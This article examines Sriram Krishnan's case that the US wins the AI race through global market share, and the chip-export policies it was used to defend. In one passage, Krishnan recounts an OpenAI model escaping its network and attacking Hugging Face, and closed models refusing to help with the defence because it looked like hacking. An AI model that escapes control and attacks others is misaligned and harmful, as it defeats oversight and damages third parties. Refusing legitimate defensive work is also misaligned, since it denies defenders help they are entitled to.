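# Sriram Krishnan's argument that the AI race is won on market share

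## What did Krishnan mean by winning the AI race on market share?

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who served as the White House's senior policy adviser on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to June 2026. In that job he argued that the United States beats China in AI if most of the world uses American chips, models and applications. He summarized the test in September 2025 as "the metric is market share." Many people who talk about an AI race mean something different by winning it, usually building the most capable systems first. A country could succeed by one measure and fail by the other, for example if it had the best model in the world but few foreign customers. The measure officials choose affects their policies, most directly on who may buy American chips.

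Krishnan's background is in consumer technology. He joined Microsoft in 2007, where he worked on the cloud service Windows Azure, and later held product jobs at Facebook, Snap and Twitter. According to his Milken Institute speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2021 and set up its first international office, in London. At the White House he worked under David Sacks, President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) credited the two men with producing America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI strategy document.

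Krishnan's argument uses several technical terms. A model is the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT or Claude. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Running a trained model to answer people's requests is called inference, and customers often pay for it by the token. Training and inference both need AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American firms Nvidia and AMD. Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. US export controls require a government license to send listed technology abroad, including the most advanced AI chips.

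The AI stack is the set of layers needed to deliver AI. Krishnan lists chips, models and applications. Others add energy and cloud services, so two people who both want a large American share of "the stack" may be counting different layers.

### What he said, and when

Krishnan adopted the market-share slogan fairly late. When he began making his case publicly in May 2025, he was arguing against the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited chip exports to most of them. *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, opens its discussion with Sacks's May 8 post: "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go." Krishnan backed Sacks on X that month, writing that they and others had been emphasizing the need for "broad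 partner ecosystems using American AI stack rather than onerous complicated regulations." He stated that aim in the post but gave no measure of success.

On May 19 he gave a much fuller account to TBPN, a technology talk show, while explaining the administration's new chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025) summarizes the interview, so the wording isn't his. In the summary, he compares the goal to the hold Microsoft gained with Windows and Office, and describes American operation of the Gulf data centers as a direct gain in market share for American cloud companies.

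Two days later, he told Bloomberg Television that for "the rest of the world," the administration wanted the "American AI stack starting from the GPUs to the models to everything on top." Transport Topics reported in *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China* that he was rejecting a plea from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for easier sales to China, and that he cited "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to GPUs inside the country. So in May 2025, the market he wanted to win did not obviously include China.

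The AI Action Plan followed in July, with more than 90 recommendations. According to Fortune, these included making it easier to export American technology to approved countries while limiting China's access. Krishnan discussed the plan in No Priors' *America’s Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan* (2025), a podcast episode from July 31. The episode description presents AI as the latest form of American cultural export and soft power, and stresses owning the "full stack" from GPUs and models to agents and software. The wording is the show's, but it matches what Krishnan said elsewhere.

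Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) quotes Krishnan on the plan's three aims, which he gave at Politico's AI & Tech Summit on September 16. The first was "Build our infrastructure," meaning data centers, computing power and energy. The second was innovation, so that American model companies have the capacity and resources to compete. The third was to "make sure the world is using the American 'stack.'" Only the third is about market share, since the first two would make sense under almost any definition of winning. He also said the world should use American chips and models, "Not Chinese models or Chinese chips."

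Reporters at the Politico event paraphrased Krishnan's claim about market share. *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share* (Whitford, 2025) reported that he had a "very simple" reason for allowing some chip sales to China, which was that they would increase the American share of the AI market. Only the words "very simple" are a direct quotation. If the paraphrase is right, Krishnan had expanded his argument since May to include China among the markets to win.

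A day later, at a summit held by the news outlet Axios, Krishnan said the line that people remember in a conversation with Axios reporter Dan Primack. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* quotes him directly as saying "the metric is market share." It paraphrases his explanation that the race is about the whole stack and about getting most of the world to use the American one, and his suggestion that counting tokens might be one way to calculate the share.

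Axios published three short accounts of that conversation, and each defines the metric slightly differently. In the first, success means most of the world using the American stack. In a recap by Axios (2025), Krishnan calls the race a "business strategy", with success measured by both the market share of US chips and global use of AI models. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), he asks for a "metric for winning" and measures success by market share relative to China. These definitions are compatible as a general ambition, but they measure different things, and the quoted words don't settle which layer of the stack he would count, in what unit, or whether to include customers inside China.

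### The reasoning behind it

Krishnan made his argument in pieces. Together with some points from people who agree with him, they form a reasonably strong case that starts with switching costs.

If a country spends heavily on American chips, its engineers optimize models to run on them and its companies build applications tuned to those models. Replacing the chips then means redoing much of that work. In the TBPN Digest summary, Krishnan argues that the difficulty of switching compounds over years and decades until moving to a Chinese alternative becomes prohibitive, even if an API (the interface through which software calls a model) exists in theory. Huang makes a similar point about developers. He said in May 2025 that China has half of the world's AI developers and that he wanted them to learn on Nvidia's architecture, or at least on American technology.

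I'd expect this lock-in to be tighter for chips than for models.

In *Tokenpolitik*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan write that many American businesses have begun experimenting with Chinese open-weight models hosted on US-based platforms. In these experiments, the businesses keep the American hosting layer of the AI stack but replace the American model. Microsoft could make Windows and Office work best together because it made both, but the AI stack has many suppliers, and some of its layers are easy to replace separately.

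The next step in the argument is that wide use brings revenue, which pays for research and leads to better products that attract more users. Krishnan's reported remarks mostly cover the reverse case, in which a rival loses revenue. Axios paraphrased him as saying that American chip sales in China take revenue away from companies like Huawei and so slow their technological progress. Axios argued that if more money helps Chinese companies build faster, it should help American ones too, and criticized the administration for demanding a cut of Nvidia's sales to China. Huang told reporters that China would be a $50 billion opportunity in 2026. How much extra revenue helps a company depends on whether money is what holds it back, since a firm short of factory capacity or electricity gains less from an extra customer.

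Krishnan also expected countries that build on American technology to stay politically tied to the United States. The TBPN summary describes the goal as permanently attaching resource-rich allies before Chinese alternatives mature. CSIS independently makes a similar argument, citing two historical precedents. Britain opposed the French-led Suez Canal, but it became essential to British trade and imperial communications, and in 1875 Britain bought the Egyptian government's 44 percent shareholding. During the Cold War, the US-backed satellite organization Intelsat and the Soviet-sponsored Intersputnik competed to connect the world through ground stations, prices, technical standards and help for developing countries. Jensen and Atalan conclude that communications infrastructure became a way of organizing "international dependence and influence."

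Suez supports the idea that heavy use creates dependence, but it also shows how a dependent country can respond. Britain disliked relying on a canal that others had built, so it bought a large stake in it. A government that runs its hospitals and ministries on American AI might likewise seek a share of the control, or a second supplier. The essay emphasizes who finances, governs, secures and benefits from infrastructure, and sales figures capture only part of that. It also calls for much more state direction than Krishnan's "business strategy" suggests, with a joint program under the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, and public financing for power plants and data centers abroad.

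The last step in the argument is the fear that a country refused American chips will buy a Chinese package and then face costs in switching to American technology later. Krishnan drew a parallel with 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. He said the difference this time was that America starts in the lead, since Nvidia, AMD and the top model developers are all American. CSIS lends the fear some support, noting that Huawei can offer a government data centers, cloud services, chips, networking, software, training and maintenance together, and that it often already knows the national telephone network and the relevant ministries. In a developing economy, an affordable package like this can make a technically weaker chip attractive. That doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make and spare for export.

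Krishnan's sense of urgency came from how narrow he thought the lead was. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. According to the TBPN summary, he saw R1 as a wake-up call and thought it had been, for a time, the only competitive alternative to OpenAI's o1. This helps explain why he cared so much about distribution. If a rival can match a new model within months, the advantage of being first is brief, whereas customers with high switching costs might stay for years. Krishnan doesn't make that connection explicitly, but it is probably the best reason for judging the race by market share rather than by a ranking of models.

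### Sacks, Kratsios, and Krishnan after the White House

Krishnan's colleagues made much the same case. Sacks told the Saudi-U.S. Investment Forum in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule had "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world," CNAS reported. That September Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, testified to a Senate subcommittee that the United States should export "cohesive AI tech stacks" combining chips, algorithms and applications. His reason also resembled Krishnan's. According to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*, Kratsios said that America had a "comfortable" lead in 2020 and that by 2024 the gap had begun to "close significantly."

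Kratsios took the message to India in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that the Diffusion Rule had put partners like India in a "supposed second tier," and he named the Action Plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. His evidence that America was ahead included the stock market value of its largest AI and chip companies and nearly $700 billion that the four largest AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure that year. Those figures measure size and investment, not share of the world's AI use.

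Krishnan announced on June 6, 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. In a post that Pulse 2.0 (2026) reproduced, he said that after a break he would help tackle "some of the large challenges facing America on AI." The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported that he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks government appointees, Sacks said Krishnan would remain an "outside adviser." When a podcast host asked about his plans on July 28, Krishnan said he would be "mysterious and vague."

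In Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, published in August 2026, Krishnan told the lawyer John Quinn that the Biden administration had been wrong to keep American technology from allies. He recalled angry ambassadors at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 asking why America would not sell them "something that a teenager in America can get access to." He still thought the United States was winning. When Quinn questioned this, Krishnan offered what he called "a little bit of a scoreboard," asking which models Quinn and his clients used (Claude and OpenAI's, Quinn said) and which AI companies had the most capital. The first question is about usage, but it samples only one American law firm. The second, like Kratsios's evidence, is about money. When Quinn added that US companies were taking up cheaper Chinese models, Krishnan conceded that "we don't have a big lead."

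By then his main worry was open-weight models. He had told TBPN in 2025 that he wanted an American one to beat its Chinese rivals decisively. A year later he judged the American ones to be "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead." He thought businesses wanted open-weight models for their low cost and the control they give. His example was an incident that July, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. As Krishnan told it, Hugging Face tried to use the leading closed models in its defense, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. A Chinese open-weight model did the job instead, though he would have much preferred an American one.

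Open-weight models fit some parts of his argument better than others. Anyone can run one without paying its developer, so wide use need not bring in the revenue that is supposed to fund the next round of research. The benefit would have to come mainly through influence. CSIS cites RAND research that describes open-weight models as instruments of soft power because they shape developer communities, technical education and standards. An American open-weight model that spread around the world would greatly raise the American share of AI use measured in tokens, but it might earn its maker very little and so barely change the American share of sales.

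## Which chip and export policies was the argument used to defend?

Krishnan first used his argument to attack the AI Diffusion Rule, and then to defend the deals and chip sales that followed. Some of the administration's other decisions fit the argument badly, including two that came in his last weeks at the White House or after he left.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with terms that depended on the destination. Companies from 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under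 the existing strict controls. All other countries, including India, the UAE and even NATO members such as Poland, faced a national cap on chip imports.

BIS let each capped country install up to 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of computing power, through 2027. The White House equated that with 50,000 advanced GPUs in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and offered to double the cap for governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with America's.

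Several exceptions loosened the cap. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A company that passed a security review could import up to 5.064 billion TPP into one country by 2027, or about 320,000 chips at the White House's conversion rate. BIS chose these limits to keep such data centers about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. American cloud companies that passed a similar review could put up to half of their computing power abroad, with at most 25 percent outside the allied countries and at most 7 percent in any one non-allied country.

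So the rule left American companies room to run much of the world's AI. It also put no new limits on foreigners using American models through apps or APIs, which matters if market share is counted in tokens, as Krishnan once suggested. It mainly restricted foreign ownership of large chip clusters. According to the summary in TBPN Digest, the rule "effectively shut allies out," which is wrong for the 18 favored allies but closer to how a government in the capped group might have seen it.

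Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status." Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised an "inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. Krishnan was making the same case for broad partnerships that month, though the announcement set no target for market share. The same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

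The formal repeal took another 18 months. Until then the rule stayed on the books under a non-enforcement policy, which left some confusion about how it related to older controls. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained that this policy never covered companies with a Chinese parent. BIS guidance from May 31, 2026 confirmed that a 2023 license requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The agency kept an exception for companies that make chips, and it kept the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips.

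### The Gulf deals

With the country caps gone, the administration could negotiate with governments one at a time. The main example is the partnership with the United Arab Emirates that President Trump announced on his Middle East trip in May 2025. That September, Krishnan told the Politico summit that the partnership was "all about ensuring the dominance of the American AI stack," Broadband Breakfast reported.

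In the TBPN Digest summary, Krishnan breaks the deal into three parts. The first is a requirement for matching investment, which he thought press coverage had overlooked. For every megawatt of data center capacity that Gulf investors build in the UAE, they must pay for a megawatt in the United States. Second, American companies would run and maintain the vast majority of the GPUs in the UAE. Third, physical checks on the chips would make diversion impractical, and controls on remote access would keep out users from countries of concern.

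Only the role for American operators directly concerns market share abroad. The matching requirement brings foreign money into American data centers, which serves the Action Plan's infrastructure goal, but it also roughly doubles what a Gulf investor has to build to get a given amount of capacity at home. A Chinese seller could try to compete by not requiring this. The security terms are meant to address the risk that a sale to a friendly country might end up helping China.

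Krishnan said Gulf customers mostly wanted inference at scale, for uses like health care, education and oil and gas processing, and were less interested in training their own large models. This fits his argument because a data center running inference produces a lot of tokens, and if American companies operate it, they gain at the cloud layer as well as the chip layer. Smaller American cloud firms such as CoreWeave and Crusoe could also compete for the work. According to Krishnan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cared mainly that the companies were American and would accept the security terms.

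The administration intended the UAE deal as a template. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Commerce had since authorized large chip purchases by G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, subject to security and reporting conditions. These approvals increase American chip sales, but G42 and Humain are local companies, so any gain for American cloud services depends on who runs the data centers. Chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia also require licenses under the November 2026 rule, which restored license requirements for several groups of countries, including the one that contains both.

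### Chip sales to China

Selling to China was harder to defend, and the administration changed its position more than once. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. In May Krishnan was still defending restrictions on China. In July the administration lifted the block, though each sale still needed a license.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke about chip sales at CSIS that month. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, he said he wasn't very worried about small-scale inference for "some Chinese app," and that the danger lay in large runs to train sophisticated models. He still wanted controls on the most powerful chips. This is a security argument for allowing limited sales, and it doesn't depend on those sales increasing American market share.

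In September, Krishnan defended the sales on both market-share and security grounds. Whitford reported the market-share reason. On security, Krishnan stressed to the audience at the Politico event that the chips were old and the quantities small. "We're not giving them our best," he said, adding that China wasn't getting enough of them either. For comparison, he pointed to Elon Musk's plan to run a million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs by early 2026. Broadband Breakfast identified the chips as Nvidia's H20 and AMD's "MI280," which is probably a slip for the MI308, the version AMD made for China.

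These two defenses are in tension. Selling China only a few weak chips can't add much to the American share of the Chinese market, and sales large enough to win that market are harder to call limited. Krishnan could answer that modest sales are enough to keep Chinese developers working with American hardware, but that depends on their habits and switching costs, and nobody knows how many chips it would take.

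The "older chips" defense fit the next decision less well. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that such licenses would be denied with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth. It gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

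That ceiling is high. The Diffusion Rule's figures, 790 million TPP for 50,000 chips, imply about 15,800 TPP for what the White House called an advanced GPU in January 2025. A year later, Chinese buyers could get chips of that class, subject to review. American companies had better chips by then, so Krishnan's point about relative power still held to some extent. But his September description of the chips as "way less powerful" fits the H20 much better than the H200.

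The limits on quantity became more specific. To get the case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that:

- sales to China won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access;
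- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.

At most one H200 can go to China for every two that go to American customers. The cap depends on American demand for that particular chip, so it stops growing once American buyers switch to newer ones. The policy puts American buyers first and lets China have some of what remains, so it is not designed to maximize market share in China.

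BIS also kept its presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, so under the rule a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States still banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips there also depend on Beijing, which has discouraged purchases.

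### The American AI Exports Program

Removing limits on exports doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy. Kratsios had learned this in Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade other governments to remove their Huawei telecom equipment. He said at CSIS that Western technology seemed better to him, but that countries "still didn't want to buy it" because the United States hadn't put together the packages needed to export it.

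The administration's American AI Exports Program promotes full packages of American chips, models and applications to allies. Of these policies, it comes closest to Krishnan's definition of winning, because it aims to sell the whole stack to customers who might otherwise choose China. CSIS describes two sources of money for the program. Through its ExportAI initiative, the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, can lend directly, guarantee loans from private banks, or insure American sellers against customers who fail to pay. The US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, reports that partner governments now ask for AI data centers more than anything else. It counts power plants, electrical grids and fiber-optic cables as parts of the stack.

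Including power plants makes sense, since a country without reliable electricity can't do much with a shipment of GPUs. But it also makes the program expensive and market share a less clear measure of success. A subsidized sale still adds to the American share, but it is weaker evidence that the customer would choose American technology at full price. CSIS supports the program, along with Pax Silica, a State Department effort to build secure technology supply chains with allies, but complains that in 2026 they were still separate initiatives without a strategy to connect them. At the end of the year, the agencies and financial tools exist, but there is little public basis for judging how much of the world's AI use they have won.

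### Policies that pull the other way

The government's cut of the revenue from chip sales to China works against the argument that American companies need that revenue. Axios noted this in September 2025, when the policy already covered earlier chips. At 25 percent, Nvidia either gives up $25 of every $100 in H200 sales or raises its prices, which makes Huawei's chips look cheaper. The cut is still compatible with a larger American market share if the alternative was no sales at all, but it is an odd choice if the goal is to fund American research and undercut Huawei.

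Limits on who may use American models raise a bigger problem. In June 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted an essay in which Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected to government control over access to new frontier models. Ball wrote that developers recover much of a model's training costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay cuts into that period. He also argued that investors had paid for the data center boom on the assumption that American AI could be sold almost everywhere. He wrote that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access."

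The figure of 100 companies seems to be a jab, not the text of a rule. The exact terms of a restriction matter a lot, including whether it lasts weeks or indefinitely and whether it treats foreign customers differently from American ones. Still, in Krishnan's terms, Ball's objection is that a foreign company that can't use the best American model sends its tokens elsewhere or settles for an older American model that Chinese ones may already match. The Diffusion Rule, which Krishnan helped to bring down, didn't restrict access through apps and APIs, so a lasting government limit on that access would be more restrictive at the model layer than the rule was.

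The clearest turn toward restriction came in November 2026, after he had left. It followed a case involving Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Associated Press reported that Singapore had investigated whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia had gone on elsewhere, and that Malaysia was investigating too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held off to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

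Smuggling a chip into China breaks the existing controls, while renting time on a chip in Malaysia could let a Chinese developer use similar hardware without moving it across the border. In announcing the new rule, BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions through remote access. Unusually, BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

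The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 chips of the January 2025 kind, so the rule would cover operations that are fairly small for the industry. Facilities that share work over a network count together toward the threshold. Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

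BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a risk of diversion. CSIS had named Brazil and Indonesia among the markets where Huawei was building relationships with governments. If licenses are slow, local buyers have more reason to consider Huawei, and Krishnan feared the same effect from the Diffusion Rule. But the requirement excludes qualifying customers based in the United States, so an American cloud company can avoid the license when it builds in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor may have to wait for one. As with the UAE deal, the policy favors American operators, even if American chipmakers lose some sales.

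When BIS announced the November rule, it said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes." That is still recognizably Krishnan's goal, though the word "legitimate" narrows it considerably. Chips rented out in Southeast Asia add to Nvidia's sales and to the share of AI running on American hardware, even when the customer is a Chinese developer. The rule gives up some of that share to deny China the computing power.

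Two weeks later, on December 3, Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee about the smuggling of American chips. In his opening remarks, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the race was "not simply about market share" or new consumer products, but about preserving American sovereignty and dominance. He said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

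In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would cooperate with any government inquiry. He described new compliance jobs at Nvidia and software to help detect smuggling, but argued that no company could stop it alone. On policy, he first argued for selling widely, saying America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." He then said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, a condition much like the one in the January rule on H200 sales. He also defended open models as important to American innovation. Huang had publicly pleaded for easier sales to China in May 2025, but he did not request them in his written statement to the committee.

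## What do critics say, and how well do the replies hold?

Scott told the Senate committee that the race was about more than market share, a milder version of what critics had said since May 2025. Some critics accept Krishnan's measure but argue that selling chips to China makes America do worse by it. Others think he is measuring the wrong thing, or that there is no race to win. Critics also complain about Krishnan himself and the industry he came from.

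### Selling chips to a competitor

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, opposed chip sales to China at the September 2025 summit where Krishnan also spoke. By Axios's summary, he argued that the sales are self-defeating for anyone who wants to own the market, because even older American chips can help improve Chinese models. A sale adds to America's share of chips once, but the model that the chip helps train can compete with American models for customers worldwide. Axios also reported him as saying that chips might be the only advantage the United States had left, and that selling them was "mortgaging our future as a country."

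Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had made a broader argument that May. In his view, who holds the computing power matters far more than the profit from making chips. The controls on China's chip industry exist to keep China short of computing power, so selling it American chips to hold back Huawei would defeat their purpose. He also thought that refusing the sales would cost little, since Nvidia could sell every chip it made elsewhere at a good profit. He would have been happy for the US government to buy any left over.

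Nvidia's results since then mostly support him. The company reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for the next quarter excluded China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). Huang had expected China to be worth $50 billion in 2026, which is about 12 percent of a year's data center revenue at the October quarter's pace. This doesn't prove that every chip withheld from China found another buyer, and the calculation would change if demand elsewhere fell.

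Krishnan replied to Amodei that exports to China take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. Sacks had made a related argument about the rest of the world, warning that strict controls could lead to a day when "Huawei is everywhere when we used to have the market to ourselves." But he said in the same interview that the leading American chips should not go to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, took a similar position at the Axios summit. So the case for selling to China itself depends heavily on the revenue argument, which works only if Chinese companies buy American chips instead of Huawei's and this deprives Huawei of money it needs.

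Beijing has hindered sales of Nvidia chips in China. Axios noted that it had just told Chinese tech giants to stop buying them when Krishnan gave his answer. By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was steering buyers toward domestic chips, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin writes that Chinese companies also needed Beijing's approval to buy the H200. He cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that they had bought none by the spring of 2026.

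They did take other Nvidia hardware. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's market share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). In late September, Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is Huawei's own claim, but it could be true of the months after IDC's count.

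Huang says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The fall to 34 percent could mean that Washington's controls gave Huawei the market, or that Beijing was determined to replace Nvidia and would have done so anyway. Sales figures can't separate the two governments' effects because both pushed in the same direction.

Axios suggested that Beijing may have been persuaded by Krishnan's argument. That is plausible, since a government that turns down better chips must want something in return. A protected market for Huawei is one obvious possibility, and independence from a supplier that Washington can cut off at any time is another. In either case, Krishnan's policy needs Beijing's cooperation, because sales approved by the Commerce Department take no business from Huawei if Beijing doesn't let the buyers complete them.

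Even completed Nvidia sales to China might not have taken much business from Huawei in 2026. In September, Huawei shelved the worldwide rollout of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an extra Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's total computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. The shortage is probably the best evidence for Amodei's side. It also makes Sacks's fear that Huawei will be everywhere look premature, although TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) links to a report that Huawei's cloud business has started to offer Ascend computing overseas.

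Money also doesn't seem to be Huawei's main constraint, since extra revenue can't buy parts that foreign suppliers aren't allowed to sell. The research group Epoch AI finds that Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power, and say that export controls restrict its most important ways to grow.

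But it can pay for research and for Chinese suppliers, and Epoch expects domestic memory production to grow considerably by 2028. Krishnan's argument could therefore become stronger later in the decade, once Huawei has chips to spare and has to compete for customers, but it is a weak defense of selling chips in 2025 or 2026.

The damage from large chip sales to China is also uncertain, because they haven't happened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It adds that Chinese companies could use the chips to build data centers abroad that compete with American ones, which would reduce the United States' share of the cloud market. This scenario helps explain the critics' alarm, but the three million figure is an assumption,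 and Beijing's reluctance kept actual H200 purchases far below it.

### What Huawei's chips can do so far

Epoch AI's estimate for a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap between Chinese and American AI hardware. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much computing equipment they could support, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site holds about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, even though Horinger is probably one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the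 site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to US export controls. Their estimate is consistent with that explanation but can't prove it, because nobody can observe how Huawei would have done with unrestricted access to foreign memory and chipmaking equipment. The comparison of two sites also leaves out most of the computing power that Chinese companies use, including Nvidia chips in China and the rented foreign capacity at issue in the Megaspeed case.

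Horinger's estimate has a more basic limit. It supports the controls that hold back Huawei's production, which cover the memory and equipment used to make chips, but it doesn't show whether restricting sales of finished chips is wise. Washington could keep all of the production controls and still sell finished H200s to Huawei's customers, roughly as the January 2026 policy allowed. If anything, the estimate helps Amodei's case, since each American chip is worth more to China when its own are scarce.

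DeepSeek's announcement of December 1, 2026 bears on another part of Krishnan's case, the difficulty of switching. The company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the inference code it runs on them. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) writes that moving to Huawei had been slow and expensive because developers had tuned most such software to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Other companies can now reuse much of DeepSeek's work. TechNode reported that in a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each response then ran at about 138 tokens per second.

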